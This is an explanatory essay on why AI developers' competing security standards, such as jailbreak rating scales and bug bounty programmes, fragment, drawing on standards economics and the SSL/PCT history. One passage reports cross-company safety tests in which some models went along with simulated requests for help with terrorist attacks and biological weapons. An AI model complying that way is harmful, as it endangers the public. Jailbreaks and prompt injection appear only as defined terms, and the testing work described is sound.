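# Competing security standards from AI developers: why companies that lead a cooperative effort can fragment it

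## What a shared security standard is and what its author gains

A security standard is a written specification that others can follow for protecting, testing, naming, rating or reporting something. Software companies have relied on such standards for decades, and the companies that make artificial intelligence (AI) models now write their own. Every company benefits when its competitors rate a flaw on the same scale or report it in the same way. The company that writes the standard also gets credit, meaning reputation, customers and influence over rules. The leader is the company that publishes the first draft or convenes the first group. Competitors may follow it or publish drafts of their own. Fragmentation occurs if two or more standards for the same job then stay in use and nobody can combine or compare their results. Convergence occurs if the main companies use one standard that replaces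 the rivals or merges them.

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is a former research director at OpenAI. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and is Anthropic's main rival. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini. SpaceX owns xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Microsoft and Amazon sell software and cloud computing, and both work closely with frontier developers.

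### Flaws, disclosure, standards and forums

*Software Vulnerability*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the term as a flaw, glitch or weakness in code that an attacker could exploit. For example, if an online shop's search box passes whatever visitors type straight to the shop's database, a visitor who types a database command instead of a product name may be able to read other customers' orders.

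Whoever finds such a flaw has to decide whom to tell. Coordinated disclosure means reporting the flaw privately, allowing time for a fix, and then publishing it. In the shop's case, a researcher writes to the company that makes the shop software, the company repairs the search box and releases an update, and the researcher then publishes the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has long handled such reports, describes the process in its guide, *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, as repeatedly asking what to do with the information and who else should know, until the answers are "nothing" and "no one". The older term was "responsible disclosure", which software makers used to criticise researchers who published before a fix existed, and researchers used to criticise software makers who were slow to fix flaws. CERT/CC prefers "coordinated" because it is neutral.

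Electropedia's *standard* (2013), an entry in an international technical vocabulary, formally defines a standard as a document established by consensus and approved by a recognised body. *What are Standards?*, from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), defines it more broadly as an agreed, documented and repeatable way of doing something. For example, one company's printer takes another company's A4 paper because both companies work to the same dimensions. Many of the specifications that AI developers publish would not meet the formal definition, since a single company wrote them and no recognised body has approved them. The broader definition is more useful here because competitors can still follow these specifications, and rivalry over a standard often begins long before any official body considers it.

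A neutral forum is a body that publishes a standard under its own name and that no single company controls. One example is the International Organization for Standardization, which publishes the A4 dimensions. A closer example for security is the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which operates the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). According to TechTarget's *vulnerability (information technology)*, CVSS rates the severity of a software flaw from 0.0 to 10.0. AI developers have the Frontier Model Forum, which was founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. It meets the definition, although its founders make the products that its standards would cover.

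### Four kinds of shared practice

Rivalry does very different amounts of damage depending on what the companies are sharing.

A protocol is a set of rules that two machines follow to exchange data. A browser and a bank's server need the same protocol to set up an encrypted connection. If the browser supports only one company's protocol and the server supports only another's, they cannot connect at all, but everybody notices the failure at once.

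Common names let people know that they are discussing the same thing. The best-known naming scheme in software security is the CVE number, which *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) defines as a public identifier for a disclosed vulnerability. Two companies can keep working while using different names for the same flaw, but somebody then has to maintain a table matching the names, and a customer who misses a match will count one flaw as two.

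Severity scales turn the features of a flaw into a rating of how serious it is. Incompatible scales are harder to reconcile than incompatible names, because the categories may have different boundaries. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, met this problem when they sorted security reports on two web browsers, Firefox and Chromium (the open-source project behind Google Chrome), into four levels from low to critical. They warned that a level in one browser's scheme has no exact equivalent in the other's. By their counts, "critical" reports make up about 2% of the rated reports for Chromium and 26% of those for Firefox. Firefox may have had worse flaws, or Mozilla, which makes it, may have applied the label more freely, and it is impossible to tell which from the ratings alone. A reader can compare the two percentages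 without ever learning that the comparison is meaningless. AI developers face the same difficulty with jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Tom's Hardware reported that many developers already had their own rating systems when the Frontier Model Forum proposed a joint one.

The remaining kind is a programme that finds or reports flaws, such as a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders for each flaw they report. Unlike two protocols, two such programmes do not have to interoperate, and a second one may simply find more bugs.

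### When a second team helps

There is good evidence that different searchers find different flaws. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 public bounty programmes on the HackerOne platform in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*. The number of bugs found grew slightly faster than the number of researchers, roughly as that number to the power 1.1, while each researcher ran out of discoveries fairly soon. No one person found most of the bugs in a programme. In the browser data, Atefi and colleagues also found that outside researchers and the browsers' own teams reported significantly different types of flaw. In each browser, a second person independently reported only about 9% of the flaws in the versions that ordinary users run. That figure understates the true overlap, since nobody can rediscover a flaw once the company has fixed it.

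AI systems that search for flaws seem to differ in much the same way. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) ran 24 combinations of an AI model and the software that operates it on one production codebase, and found 265 confirmed security flaws in total. The best single combination, run twice, found 60.4% of them, and 14.3% were found by only one model. Simecek and colleagues at AISLE, a flaw-finding company, had ten smaller models try to rediscover 95 known flaws. Four passes by the strongest model found 65, and one pass by each of the four leading models would find slightly more, 68 on average. Combining models made a bigger difference to cost, as twelve passes split among three inexpensive models found 70 flaws for $66, while the strongest model's four passes cost $128.

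Competitors can also usefully test each other's models. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reported that the two companies ran safety tests on one another's models in August 2025 to find blind spots. OpenAI found that Claude models were more prone than its own to certain jailbreaks. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models went along with simulated requests for help with terrorist attacks and biological weapons. But the exercise did not produce a common measure, and Anthropic acknowledged that its test set-up might have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. Developers still did most testing themselves in November 2026, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

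Parallel searching also has drawbacks. One is that programmes compete for searchers. In the simplest of the statistical models that Maillart and colleagues fitted, each new bounty programme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to every existing programme. Another is duplication, which has burdened the volunteers who maintain the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. In the comment *Significant raise of reports*, wtarreau (2026), a member of the kernel's security list, recalled two or three reports a week about two years earlier and counted five to ten a day in early 2026. Most of the new reports were correct, but every day two different people now reported the same bug, which had never happened before. By May the kernel's chief developer, Linus Torvalds, was calling the private list "almost entirely unmanageable". He blamed researchers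 who ran the same AI tools on the same code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*.

The benefit of a second team depends on whether it searches differently and whether someone can merge the results. Competition to find flaws can be healthy, but competing report formats burden the volunteers who receive reports from several companies' programmes and have to merge them by hand. Someone also has to fix the flaws. In April 2026, Trey Ford of the bounty company Bugcrowd said of Anthropic's and OpenAI's competing programmes, in CRN's *Anthropic-OpenAI Race Obscures The Real Cybersecurity Breakdown*, that the bottleneck "was never the AI model" and pointed to the human work of fixing flaws.

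### What an author gains and a follower gives up

The most obvious gain is customers' trust. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that Anthropic's commercial success follows from its aim of building safe AI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). He is describing his own company's product, so his statement is better evidence of what he believes than of why customers buy. CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* attributes much of the company's growth to businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work.

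A security programme can also help a company recruit. Maillart and colleagues describe how Uber designed its 2016 bug bounty partly to find and hire security experts. They thought this unwise, since researchers with no hope of a job might stop taking part. The author of a well-known standard plausibly attracts specialists in a similar way, though the evidence for that is weaker.

The author of a standard can also gain influence over the law. Officials who need a rule quickly have good reason to start from an existing draft, whose author will have chosen the terms and thresholds. *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, a July 2026 article in the trade publication Techzine, interprets Anthropic's proposals on jailbreaks as an attempt to gain such influence by writing rules for the whole industry.

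Even without a regulator, a standard's author can write rules that suit its own product. Cisco, which sells networking and security products, is a clear example. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) wrote that organisations faced "a fragmented landscape of security guidance" and then added Cisco's own framework. They compared it with existing schemes on seven points. Cisco's framework got a "yes" on all seven, and no other scheme got more than one. The ratings may well be fair, but Cisco's staff chose the seven points, and several of them match the framework's design principles.

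Writing a standard also carries risks. CNA reports that Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its share sale that its public positions on AI regulation and safety could bring political backlash.

Much of a follower's loss comes from using a standard that carries a competitor's name. Cisco's framework, for example, gives the code AITech-1.1 to direct prompt injection, an attack in which someone types instructions that override the ones the model is supposed to follow. A competing security company that adopted the framework would print Cisco's codes in its own reports, which would advertise Cisco to its customers. It would also have to relabel its old records or give up comparing them with new ones. Whenever Cisco revised the framework, the competitor would have to revise its products, perhaps with no say in the changes. A neutral forum removes the advertising and can give followers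 a vote, although a leader whose draft the forum adopts may keep much of its influence over the content. Whether a company should accept the remaining loss depends on how much it gains from compatibility. Economists have modelled this trade-off formally.

### Evidence about motives

A wish for credit may explain some rival standards, but companies rarely put that motive on record, so it helps to separate what a company did, what reason it gave, and what observers inferred. Cisco, for example, published a framework and said it was meant to bridge gaps in existing ones. An observer could plausibly infer that Cisco also wanted to be known as the framework's author, but nothing in the document confirms it.

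A company's stated reason for acting shouldn't be automatically believed or dismissed. Anthropic's prospectus says the company's purpose is to develop advanced AI "for the benefit of humanity". The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counts 42 uses of the term "Company Purpose" in the document and is plainly sceptical. The prospectus is good evidence of how Anthropic wants investors to see it, and the column is evidence of how one critic sees it, but neither shows why Anthropic published any particular security standard.

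The timing is also weak evidence that OpenAI was reacting to Anthropic. Anthropic announced a flaw-finding model on 7 April 2026 and OpenAI announced one on 14 April, according to Jonny Scott of the IT company Phoenix Software (*Why Anthropic’s closed approach may be safer than OpenAI’s*). CRN wrote that OpenAI had "responded", but also noted that OpenAI had opened its programme for security researchers in early February, two months before Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI may have hurried its April release because of Anthropic, or it may have been following its own plan.

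## The economics of joining or rivalling a leader's standard

Economists usually treat the choice of a standard as a coordination game, in which each player does best by matching the other. Two companies can agree easily if neither cares which design they share, but agreement is harder when each prefers its own. Game theorists call this second version the battle of the sexes, after a couple who prefer different entertainments but would both rather attend either one together than spend the evening apart.

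Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, describe a game between two companies with rival designs. If both adopt the same design, each gets C, and the company that prefers that design gets an extra D. If each adopts its own favourite, both get B. If C is larger than B, the game has two equilibria, one on each design, because a company that left the shared design alone would be worse off. When D is close to zero, almost any way of choosing between the designs works. As D grows, each company pushes harder for the design it prefers.

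Several things can make D large. A company may have customers already using its design, a head start in building products for it, or patents it hopes to license. It may also want the standard to cover the parts of a product where it has no advantage and leave out the parts where it has one. Credit for authorship, which Farrell and Simcoe do not list among these reasons, enters the game in the same way, as a benefit only the winner gets.

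Uncertainty about what competitors want is a separate obstacle. *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Farrell and Saloner, 1985) found that the benefits of a common standard can trap an industry in an inferior one when companies have incomplete information, but not when they have identical preferences and full information. Farrell and Saloner called this "excess inertia". A company that is willing to switch may wait because it cannot be sure that anyone will follow. If two companies both privately want to switch, talking honestly is enough to let them do so, but if they want different things, each has a reason to exaggerate.

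### A worked example

In this illustrative example, each of two developers gets 10 from a common standard, or 6 if there are two standards. A developer gains another 3 if a standard in use bears its name, and loses 2 if it joins a standard that bears its rival's name. If a neutral forum publishes the standard, the developers share the credit and each gains another 1.

| Outcome | Leader | Rival | Total |
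|---|---|---|---|
| Rival joins the leader's standard | 10 + 3 = 13 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 21 |
| Each uses its own standard | 6 + 3 = 9 | 6 + 3 = 9 | 18 |
| Both use a neutral forum's standard | 10 + 1 = 11 | 10 + 1 = 11 | 22 |

Once the leader has published the standard under its own name, the rival gets 8 by joining and 9 by staying out, so it stays out. That choice gains the rival 1 but leaves the leader 4 worse off. Both would have done better in the neutral forum.

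The game is no longer a battle of the sexes, because the rival now does better alone than by following. Joining gains it 4 in compatibility but sets it back 5 in credit, since it forgoes 3 and loses another 2. A common standard under the leader's name is stable only when the follower values compatibility more than the credit at stake.

Whether a rival joins the leader's standard depends on what the companies are sharing. Suppose having two standards were worth only 2 to each developer, as it might be for incompatible protocols. The rival would then get 5 by staying out and still get 8 by joining, so it would join, even if reluctantly. The original numbers probably fit severity scales better, since two companies with different scales can both keep selling. The table leaves out customers who try to compare the ratings, so it understates the total harm from fragmentation.

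A leader may put its own name on the draft even when a neutral forum is better for both, because it has to decide before it knows what the rival will do. Let q be the leader's estimate of the chance that the rival joins. Publishing under its own name is then worth 13q + 9(1 − q) to the leader, which exceeds the forum's 11 whenever q is more than one half. A leader that knew the rival's payoffs would set q at zero and go to the forum. One that wrongly believed the rival valued its own name at 1 instead of 3 would expect it to join, since joining would give the rival 8 and publishing its own standard only 7. So a leader can cause fragmentation while expecting to prevent it, and its decision to publish under its own name is poor evidence that it cared more about credit than about agreement.

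A concession could also persuade the rival to join the leader's standard. Suppose the leader makes the rival a co-editor, which lowers the leader's payoff by 1.5 in lost credit and control and raises the rival's by 1.2. The leader ends up with 11.5 and the rival with 9.2, and both prefer this to separate standards. The bargain fails if the rival places little value on what the leader is willing to give.

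### Committees and markets

Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, used a simple model of two companies to compare committees and markets as ways to reach a common standard. In the committee, the companies talk and negotiate before either makes an irrevocable choice. In the market, they do not talk, and they coordinate if one commits and the other then follows.

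Each method corresponds to a well-known game. The market resembles "grab the dollar", in which either of two players can grab a dollar in any round, but both lose if they grab at the same time. Grabbing means committing to one's own design, and if both firms do so at once, the industry ends up with two standards. The committee resembles a war of attrition, in which each side holds out for its own design, and delay hurts both until one gives in.

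The committee is slower but more likely to reach a common standard, and Farrell and Saloner found that it does better overall even after allowing for the value of speed. They also studied a hybrid in which companies negotiate but may commit unilaterally at any time. In their model, allowing these commitments improves the committee's performance. A plausible reason is that once one side commits, the other no longer gains by holding out, so the waiting ends.

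This result is the best theoretical defence of a company that publishes its own draft while talks continue. But it assumes battle-of-the-sexes payoffs, under which the other company would rather follow than go alone. With the payoffs in the worked example, a rival would respond to the leader's draft by publishing its own.

Companies may disagree about which kind of competition they want. In *Choosing How to Compete*, Besen and Farrell (1994) distinguished competition to establish a standard from conventional competition between products that all follow the same one. The two kinds call for different tactics and may use up different amounts of the industry's profits. Besen and Farrell concluded that when companies prefer different kinds, either preference may prevail. In the worked example, the leader wants both developers to compete within its standard, but the rival prefers to compete with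 a standard of its own.

Competitors in a standards contest usually try to win early adopters and to persuade everyone else that their side will win. Persuasion can work even without a better product, because users want the standard that others choose. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, explained why early users matter. When an industry moves gradually to a new standard, those who switch first bear most of the temporary incompatibility, which discourages them from moving. But users who stay with the old standard are stranded if the others do switch, and the industry may then move too readily. A temporary price cut at the right moment can keep a competitor out permanently.

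Announcing a product before it exists is another such tactic. Farrell and Simcoe cite research on DIVX, a competitor to the DVD, whose early announcement temporarily slowed purchases of DVD players. A company that announces a forthcoming security standard might likewise lead customers to put off adopting a competitor's, whether or not it meant to.

Customers who fear choosing the losing standard may also delay buying until the competition is settled. This seems to have happened with 56K modems, which connected home computers to the internet over telephone lines in the late 1990s. Two incompatible technologies competed until the industry adopted a compromise that used elements of both. Competing protocols for web encryption gave way to TLS in a similar way.

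### What agreement costs in time

The committee's main weakness is delay, and unusually good evidence shows how much of it comes from commercial rivalry. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2012) models a committee in which each member sponsors one proposal and the winner needs everyone's consent. In every round, members incur a cost to take part and may improve their proposals. The member with the best proposal then makes an offer, which can include concessions to the others. If anyone refuses, the committee goes to another round.

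Some of this delay is useful because the proposals get better. In the model, the search for consensus takes too long only when winning brings a private benefit and concessions are inefficient, meaning the giver loses more than the receiver gains. A company that wants to be known as the author of a standard gets such a benefit from winning. Cash payments would be the most efficient concession, but standards bodies often restrict them, partly for fear of antitrust lawsuits, so members trade technical compromises and licensing promises instead.

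Simcoe tested the model on the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards. The data cover 2,601 drafts that IETF working groups received between 1993 and 2003 and that were revised at least once. During this period the IETF changed from a largely academic community into one where large companies had money at stake. Simcoe measured the change with a "suit-to-beard" ratio, the percentage of email domains on a group's mailing list that ended in .com or .net.

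Comparing commercial and academic groups could mislead, since commercial groups might also have harder technical problems. The IETF publishes some drafts as standards and others as informational or experimental documents, which go through the same process but do not receive its endorsement. These unendorsed documents serve as a control because companies have much less reason to fight over them. Drafts that became standards took 774 days on average, and the others took 595.

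Each additional percentage point of "suits" widened that gap between standards and unendorsed documents by 7.8 days. Commercial participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies nearly eight additional months for a typical standard. The 7.8-day estimate falls to 5.4 days when Simcoe compares only drafts from the same working group. It rises to 12.3 days when he corrects for the possibility that groups moved controversial drafts off the standards track. The effect was stronger for standards close to the applications that people use, where innovation was faster and companies had more products to protect.

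The share of commercial email domains measures conflict only indirectly, and it cannot distinguish a wish for credit from the influence of patents or a head start in product development. The data also don't show that all the extra time was wasted. In earlier drafts of the paper, Simcoe found that slower standards later received more citations, although important standards may simply attract both arguments and citations. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if companies delay agreement because they want their own design to win. Simcoe suggests that the same reasoning applies to certification programmes and codes of conduct, where the conflict may produce competing standards instead of delays within a committee.

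In the worked example, if the forum's delay reduces each developer's payoff by d, the forum is worth 11 − d to each, and separate standards are worth 9. The forum is therefore worse than open rivalry if d is more than 2. If each month of delay reduced the payoff by a quarter of a point, the forum's advantage would be gone after eight months.

Even a shorter delay makes the leader more willing to gamble. It now publishes alone if 13q + 9(1 − q) exceeds 11 − d, that is, if q exceeds (2 − d)/4. With a delay that lowers its payoff by 1, the leader publishes alone if the chance that the rival will join is more than one in four, rather than one in two, so a slow forum loses some leaders who would have stayed in a faster one.

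Changing a committee's rules can reduce the delay. Farrell and Simcoe's *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* models a committee whose members cannot pay each other or reach a real compromise, and where only a proposal's sponsor knows how good it is. Sponsors with better proposals hold out longer, so waiting helps to select the better one. But the harm from delay can outweigh the benefit of a better standard, and then it would be better to choose at random immediately. Letting a neutral outsider break deadlocks can work better than either method, even if the outsider knows nothing about the proposals' quality.

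### Choosing a friendly forum

A forum's neutrality matters as much as its speed, and a leader often has some choice of forum. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping*, studied how sponsors use that choice. The sponsor may own a patented technology or be a "mere" sponsor of an idea, so the model covers a company whose only stake is authorship. The sponsor wants users to adopt its proposal and needs a certifier to persuade them of its worth. Certifiers differ in how they weigh the sponsor's interests against the quality users receive.

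Approval from a certifier that the sponsor controls would be easy to get but would persuade nobody, so the sponsor chooses the friendliest certifier whose approval will still convince users. Users need little persuading to accept a strong proposal, so a friendly certifier is enough, but a doubtful proposal needs a stricter one. Lerner and Tirole found that if there are few certifiers, the sponsor has to make more concessions to users than it would like.

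*The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2005) examined the procedures of real standards bodies and found some evidence for this. Bodies that were more oriented towards sponsors demanded fewer concessions from them, and standards tended to be better when their sponsors had selected friendlier bodies. Both findings fit the model and count against assuming that a standard from a friendly body must be bad.

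Forum shopping is more damaging when competing sponsors do it. Each can choose or create a standards body that suits it, and these bodies then entrench a division they might have helped resolve. The rival camps behind Blu-ray and HD-DVD, two high-definition video disc formats, each set up a forum to promote their own format. The IETF tries to prevent this within its own organization by requiring a steering group to approve every new working group.

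In the worked example, the rival stays in the forum only if it gets more than 9 there. It starts with 11, so any combination of delay and favouritism that takes away more than 2 will drive it out. A leader that picks a forum that customers consider neutral but the rival considers biased towards the leader may end up with the same two standards, each now backed by a committee.

### Free riding and the weakest link

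In the models so far, companies need their standards to match. Security adds another difficulty because one company's effort can protect others that contributed nothing.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes three ways in which several people's efforts can combine. Under total effort, security depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, as with a city wall whose strength depends on all its builders. Under weakest link, it depends on the smallest effort, as with a wall that is only as good as its lowest point. Under best shot, it depends only on the greatest effort, as when a city has several walls and the highest one determines how well it is protected.

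In the two-player version, player i chooses an effort x<sub>i</sub> at a cost of c<sub>i</sub> per unit and receives v<sub>i</sub> if the system works. Its expected payoff is P(F(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>))v<sub>i</sub> − c<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>, where P is the probability that the system works and F is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of the two efforts. Each player considers only its own cost and benefit, so when F is the sum or the maximum, the players put in less effort than would be best for them jointly.

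Suppose one company, acting alone, would raise its effort to 5, and another would stop at 3. If security depends on their total effort, the first company supplies all 5 and the second supplies nothing. The result is the same if security depends only on the higher of the two efforts (best shot). If it depends only on the lower (weakest link), effort above the other company's level is wasted, so the two match. Any common level from 0 to 3 is an equilibrium, although both companies are best off at 3.

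Moving first has opposite effects in these cases. When security depends on the weakest link, the first company can choose an effort of 3, knowing that the other will match it, and this eliminates the worse equilibria. When security depends on total effort, moving first never increases security and may reduce it. If the company that is keener on security moves first, it may do nothing and leave the other to supply an effort of 3.

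Writing a security standard seems closest to the best-shot case, since one good draft can serve everybody. Applying safeguards may be closer to the weakest-link case, because someone looking for help with a harmful task needs only one capable AI model that will provide it. The least careful developer may therefore largely determine how safe the public is. Varian found that reliability in the weakest-link case falls as more players join, provided that their costs differ, because a larger group is more likely to include a player who finds effort expensive. He also suggested that a legal standard of due care could serve as a focal point, helping everyone settle on the best of the many possible levels of effort. Two competing standards of care would presumably be less effective at this.

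Sharing information about attacks can also lead companies to spend less on their own security. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two companies that each spend money to reduce the chance of a breach. Each also shares some fraction of its security knowledge, which reduces the other's need to spend. If an outside body can enforce the sharing, both companies' total expected costs fall, but security may rise or fall, depending on how much each company cuts its spending in response.

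Gordon and colleagues show that when companies choose freely how much to share, the only equilibrium is for neither to share anything. The simplest version of their model illustrates why. Suppose that each company would spend 10 on security if it worked alone, and that sharing gives each company the benefit of half the other's spending. If both share, each can spend about 6.7 and be as secure as it was at 10. If one stops sharing, the other goes back to spending 10, and the first still benefits from half of that, so it needs to spend only 5. The other company now gains nothing by sharing and may as well stop too, which returns both to spending 10.

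They reached this result even without including the more obvious obstacle, that a company may profit when a competitor suffers a breach. As a remedy, they propose that the sharing organisation charge each member for the other members' losses, less a fixed subsidy. The version they analyse would be hard to implement, because the organisation would have to know each member's potential losses and how that member's spending affects its risk.

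Credit is a cruder incentive but much easier to provide. A company that publishes a finding or a draft under its own name gains recognition even if all its competitors use the work for free. The leader may have written its work because it wanted that recognition, and the same wish makes a rival refuse to join.

### The case for competing standards

The worked example assumes that one common standard is as good as another, and that everyone knows what a good one looks like. Neither is likely to be true early in a technology's life. Using several designs at once provides evidence that a committee could not get from discussion. It may also show that a single standard was unnecessary. Bluetooth began as a standard for home networking, lost that market to Wi-Fi, and came to be used in headsets and keyboards. Many digital image formats have lasted because they offer different trade-offs between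 quality and file size. Farrell and Simcoe borrow the term "standards swarms" for cases like these, where the demand for variety outweighs the benefits of compatibility.

An early common standard can also lock in a mistake. The familiar example is the QWERTY keyboard layout, which some economists regard as an inferior design that survived because everyone had already learned it. Others dispute the evidence and argue that markets usually move to a better standard when the benefits exceed the costs of switching. Farrell and Simcoe consider the question hard to settle because nobody can randomly give inferior designs a head start. They also cite work suggesting that a government might do well to prolong a contest between standards if choosing the wrong one would be very costly. This is a serious argument for waiting in a young field such as the rating of jailbreaks, where few people can be confident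 of having the right categories.

The argument for letting standards compete is weaker when nobody can tell which one works better. Users can notice which of two rival modems is faster, but two scales for rating the severity of security flaws may coexist for years without any comparable test, particularly if each company uses only its own scale and rates only its own products. Competition would be more informative if both companies rated the same set of flaws and published the results.

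Competition between standards groups can also discourage delay within them. Van Wegberg (2003) studied the many standards bodies and industry alliances in information technology and took a middle position on whether having so many was harmful. Rivalry between coalitions may prevent a common standard, but negotiation inside a single coalition has its own problems, including members who deliberately delay. Such delays are less effective if participants can leave for another group.

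Rival standards also cause fewer problems when somebody can convert one into the other or users can support both. Most shops accept several payment cards, and most software reads several file formats. A converter lets each company keep its own name and design, but it may lose information, especially when it translates between severity scales.

Perhaps the best argument for letting companies take credit is that somebody has to write the first draft of a standard. Farrell and Simcoe note that private companies have little incentive to contribute technology before they see a commercial opportunity, so very early standards depend heavily on universities and government laboratories. When every company has free access to improvements, each has less reason to pay for them.

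This problem doesn't arise in the worked example because writing a draft there doesn't reduce a developer's payoff. Suppose instead that it reduces the payoff by 5.5, and that each developer gets 6 if there is no shared standard. A developer that wrote the draft alone for a neutral forum would get 11 − 5.5 = 5.5, which is less than 6, so it wouldn't write one. Under its own name, with the rival joining, it would get 13 − 5.5 = 7.5, so it writes the draft. The rival now joins, because joining gives it 8 and writing a competing draft would give it only 9 − 5.5 = 3.5. Here credit produces both the standard and the agreement on it. The forum could also achieve this by splitting the work equally, giving each developer 8.25, but each would still prefer the other to do the work.

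A rival therefore has the least reason to join when a standard takes little work to draft. With these payoffs, it writes its own whenever doing so costs less than 1. Protocols need working software and extensive testing, which discourages imitation. A small team may be able to write a rating scale or a list of categories in a few weeks, so fragmentation is probably more likely for these, even though credit is also less necessary as a reward for writing the first draft.

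More credit does not always produce better drafts either. In their model of committees, Farrell and Simcoe found that reducing members' vested interest in winning can strengthen their incentive to improve their proposals beforehand. Companies also sometimes give up control because they gain more from wide adoption. Researchers at Xerox used a standards body to give away Ethernet, the protocol that connects computers on a local network. This assured other companies that they could build products for it without Xerox raising the price of access later.

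## Web encryption and payment cards, 1994–2006: rival company standards that merged

Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, faced a choice much like Xerox's. It wanted people to shop online, but whatever a shopper typed into a web page crossed the internet unencrypted. In 1994 Netscape began work on Secure Sockets Layer (SSL), a protocol to fix this. Kipp Hickman built SSL 2.0, the first public version, in about three months, and Netscape shipped it in March 1995, according to Feisty Duck's *The Legend of Kipp Hickman*.

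SSL sets up a private connection between a browser and a website's server. Barbara Fox, who later negotiated over the protocol for Microsoft, described the steps in an essay (Fox (2002), *Internet TAO*). The browser requests a secure connection. The server accepts, chooses an encryption method, and sends its certificate, a signed file that links the site's name to a public key. The browser then checks that the signature traces back to an authority whose key came with the browser. Usually, the browser then generates a secret and encrypts it with the site's public key, so that only the site can read it. Both sides derive their keys from that secret and encrypt everything they send. They also attach an authentication code to each message, a short value computed from the message and a secret key, which exposes tampering.

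Netscape sought the IETF's endorsement early. It submitted a draft in April 1995, as the IETF's record for *The SSL Protocol* (1995) shows. In July, Netscape's chief scientist, Taher Elgamal, chaired an IETF session that proposed a working group to standardise SSL, according to the minutes by Fernandez (1995), *Secure Socket Layer BOF (SSL)*. Microsoft had not yet published a rival protocol.

### Microsoft's rival protocol

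On 27 September 1995 Microsoft published Private Communication Technology (PCT). In its press release, Microsoft said that PCT built on SSL, offered the specification free to anyone and named seven supporting companies. Hawk (1995) copied the release to a mailing list in *Microsoft & new Internet Security specs*.

PCT fixed real weaknesses in SSL, including one involving key lengths. US export rules limited encryption keys to 40 bits in software sold abroad, which allows only about a trillion possible keys. SSL used the same keys for its authentication codes, so anyone who could break the encryption could also forge messages. *The Private Communication Technology Protocol* (Benaloh, Lampson and colleagues, 1995) gave the authentication codes separate keys, which could be much longer.

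They also fixed a flaw in how users prove their identity with certificates. Suppose a bank lets customers read notices over a weakly encrypted connection but requires strong encryption for transfers. In SSL, the customer's proof of identity did not depend on the strength of the encryption, so an attacker who had broken a weak session could use that session to pose as the customer in a strong one. PCT prevented this by tying the proof to the encryption method.

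The opening messages of a connection travel unencrypted, so an attacker might alter them to make both sides choose a weak encryption method. PCT let both sides check afterwards whether the messages had been altered. Benaloh and colleagues noted that SSL 3.0, which Netscape was already designing, had a similar check. They argued that attackers could evade it by changing the version number, because SSL 3.0 remained fully compatible with SSL 2.0.

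PCT also set up connections faster. It needed at most two messages in each direction, and only one when a browser without its own certificate resumed an earlier session. Servers could use its version numbers to tell PCT browsers from SSL browsers, so a website could support both protocols if its software maker was willing to maintain both.

Some developers doubted that Microsoft's main concern was security. One who had put SSL 2.0 into a browser asked whether Microsoft had found major flaws in SSL or wanted to "own" the market for internet security software, and thought it was the second (message posted by Hettinga, 1995). According to O'Reilly's *Appendix B. The SSL/TLS Protocol*, PCT annoyed much of the industry, which accused Microsoft of having no interest in working with standards bodies. Microsoft did file PCT with the IETF as an Internet-Draft, but anyone may file one, and doing so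 gives up no control. The company could easily have wanted both better security and the leading position, and we can't tell from PCT's technical merits which mattered more.

### A merger proposal that looked like a takeover

Tim Dierks, who wrote sample code for SSL 3.0 under contract to Netscape, gave the most direct account of the company's motive in a 2014 blog post (copy at dotat.at). He recalled that Netscape wanted to fix SSL 2.0 but "wasn't going to let Microsoft take leadership/ownership in the standard", so it developed SSL 3.0.

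This is good evidence that credit mattered, but it comes from a contractor's memory almost twenty years later, and the order of events was less simple than he recalled. Netscape's Phil Karlton dated the first public comments on SSL 3.0 to August 1995, in a message that Fox (1996) quoted in a reply. PCT therefore can't have prompted the start of that work unless Netscape knew about it before Microsoft announced it, but it may still have influenced the result. Fox pointed out that separate key lengths and a shorter opening exchange appeared in SSL only after Microsoft had published PCT. The PCT draft contains both, although that doesn't prove Netscape copied them.

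In April 1996 Microsoft proposed combining the protocols in a Secure Transport Layer Protocol (STLP), which used SSL 3.0 as the base and added features from PCT. Fox (1996) told the IETF's mailing list that Microsoft would have preferred to start from PCT 2.0, but feared that this would cause a fight and delay a common standard. Microsoft accepted that it might appear to be abandoning PCT and the companies that had backed it.

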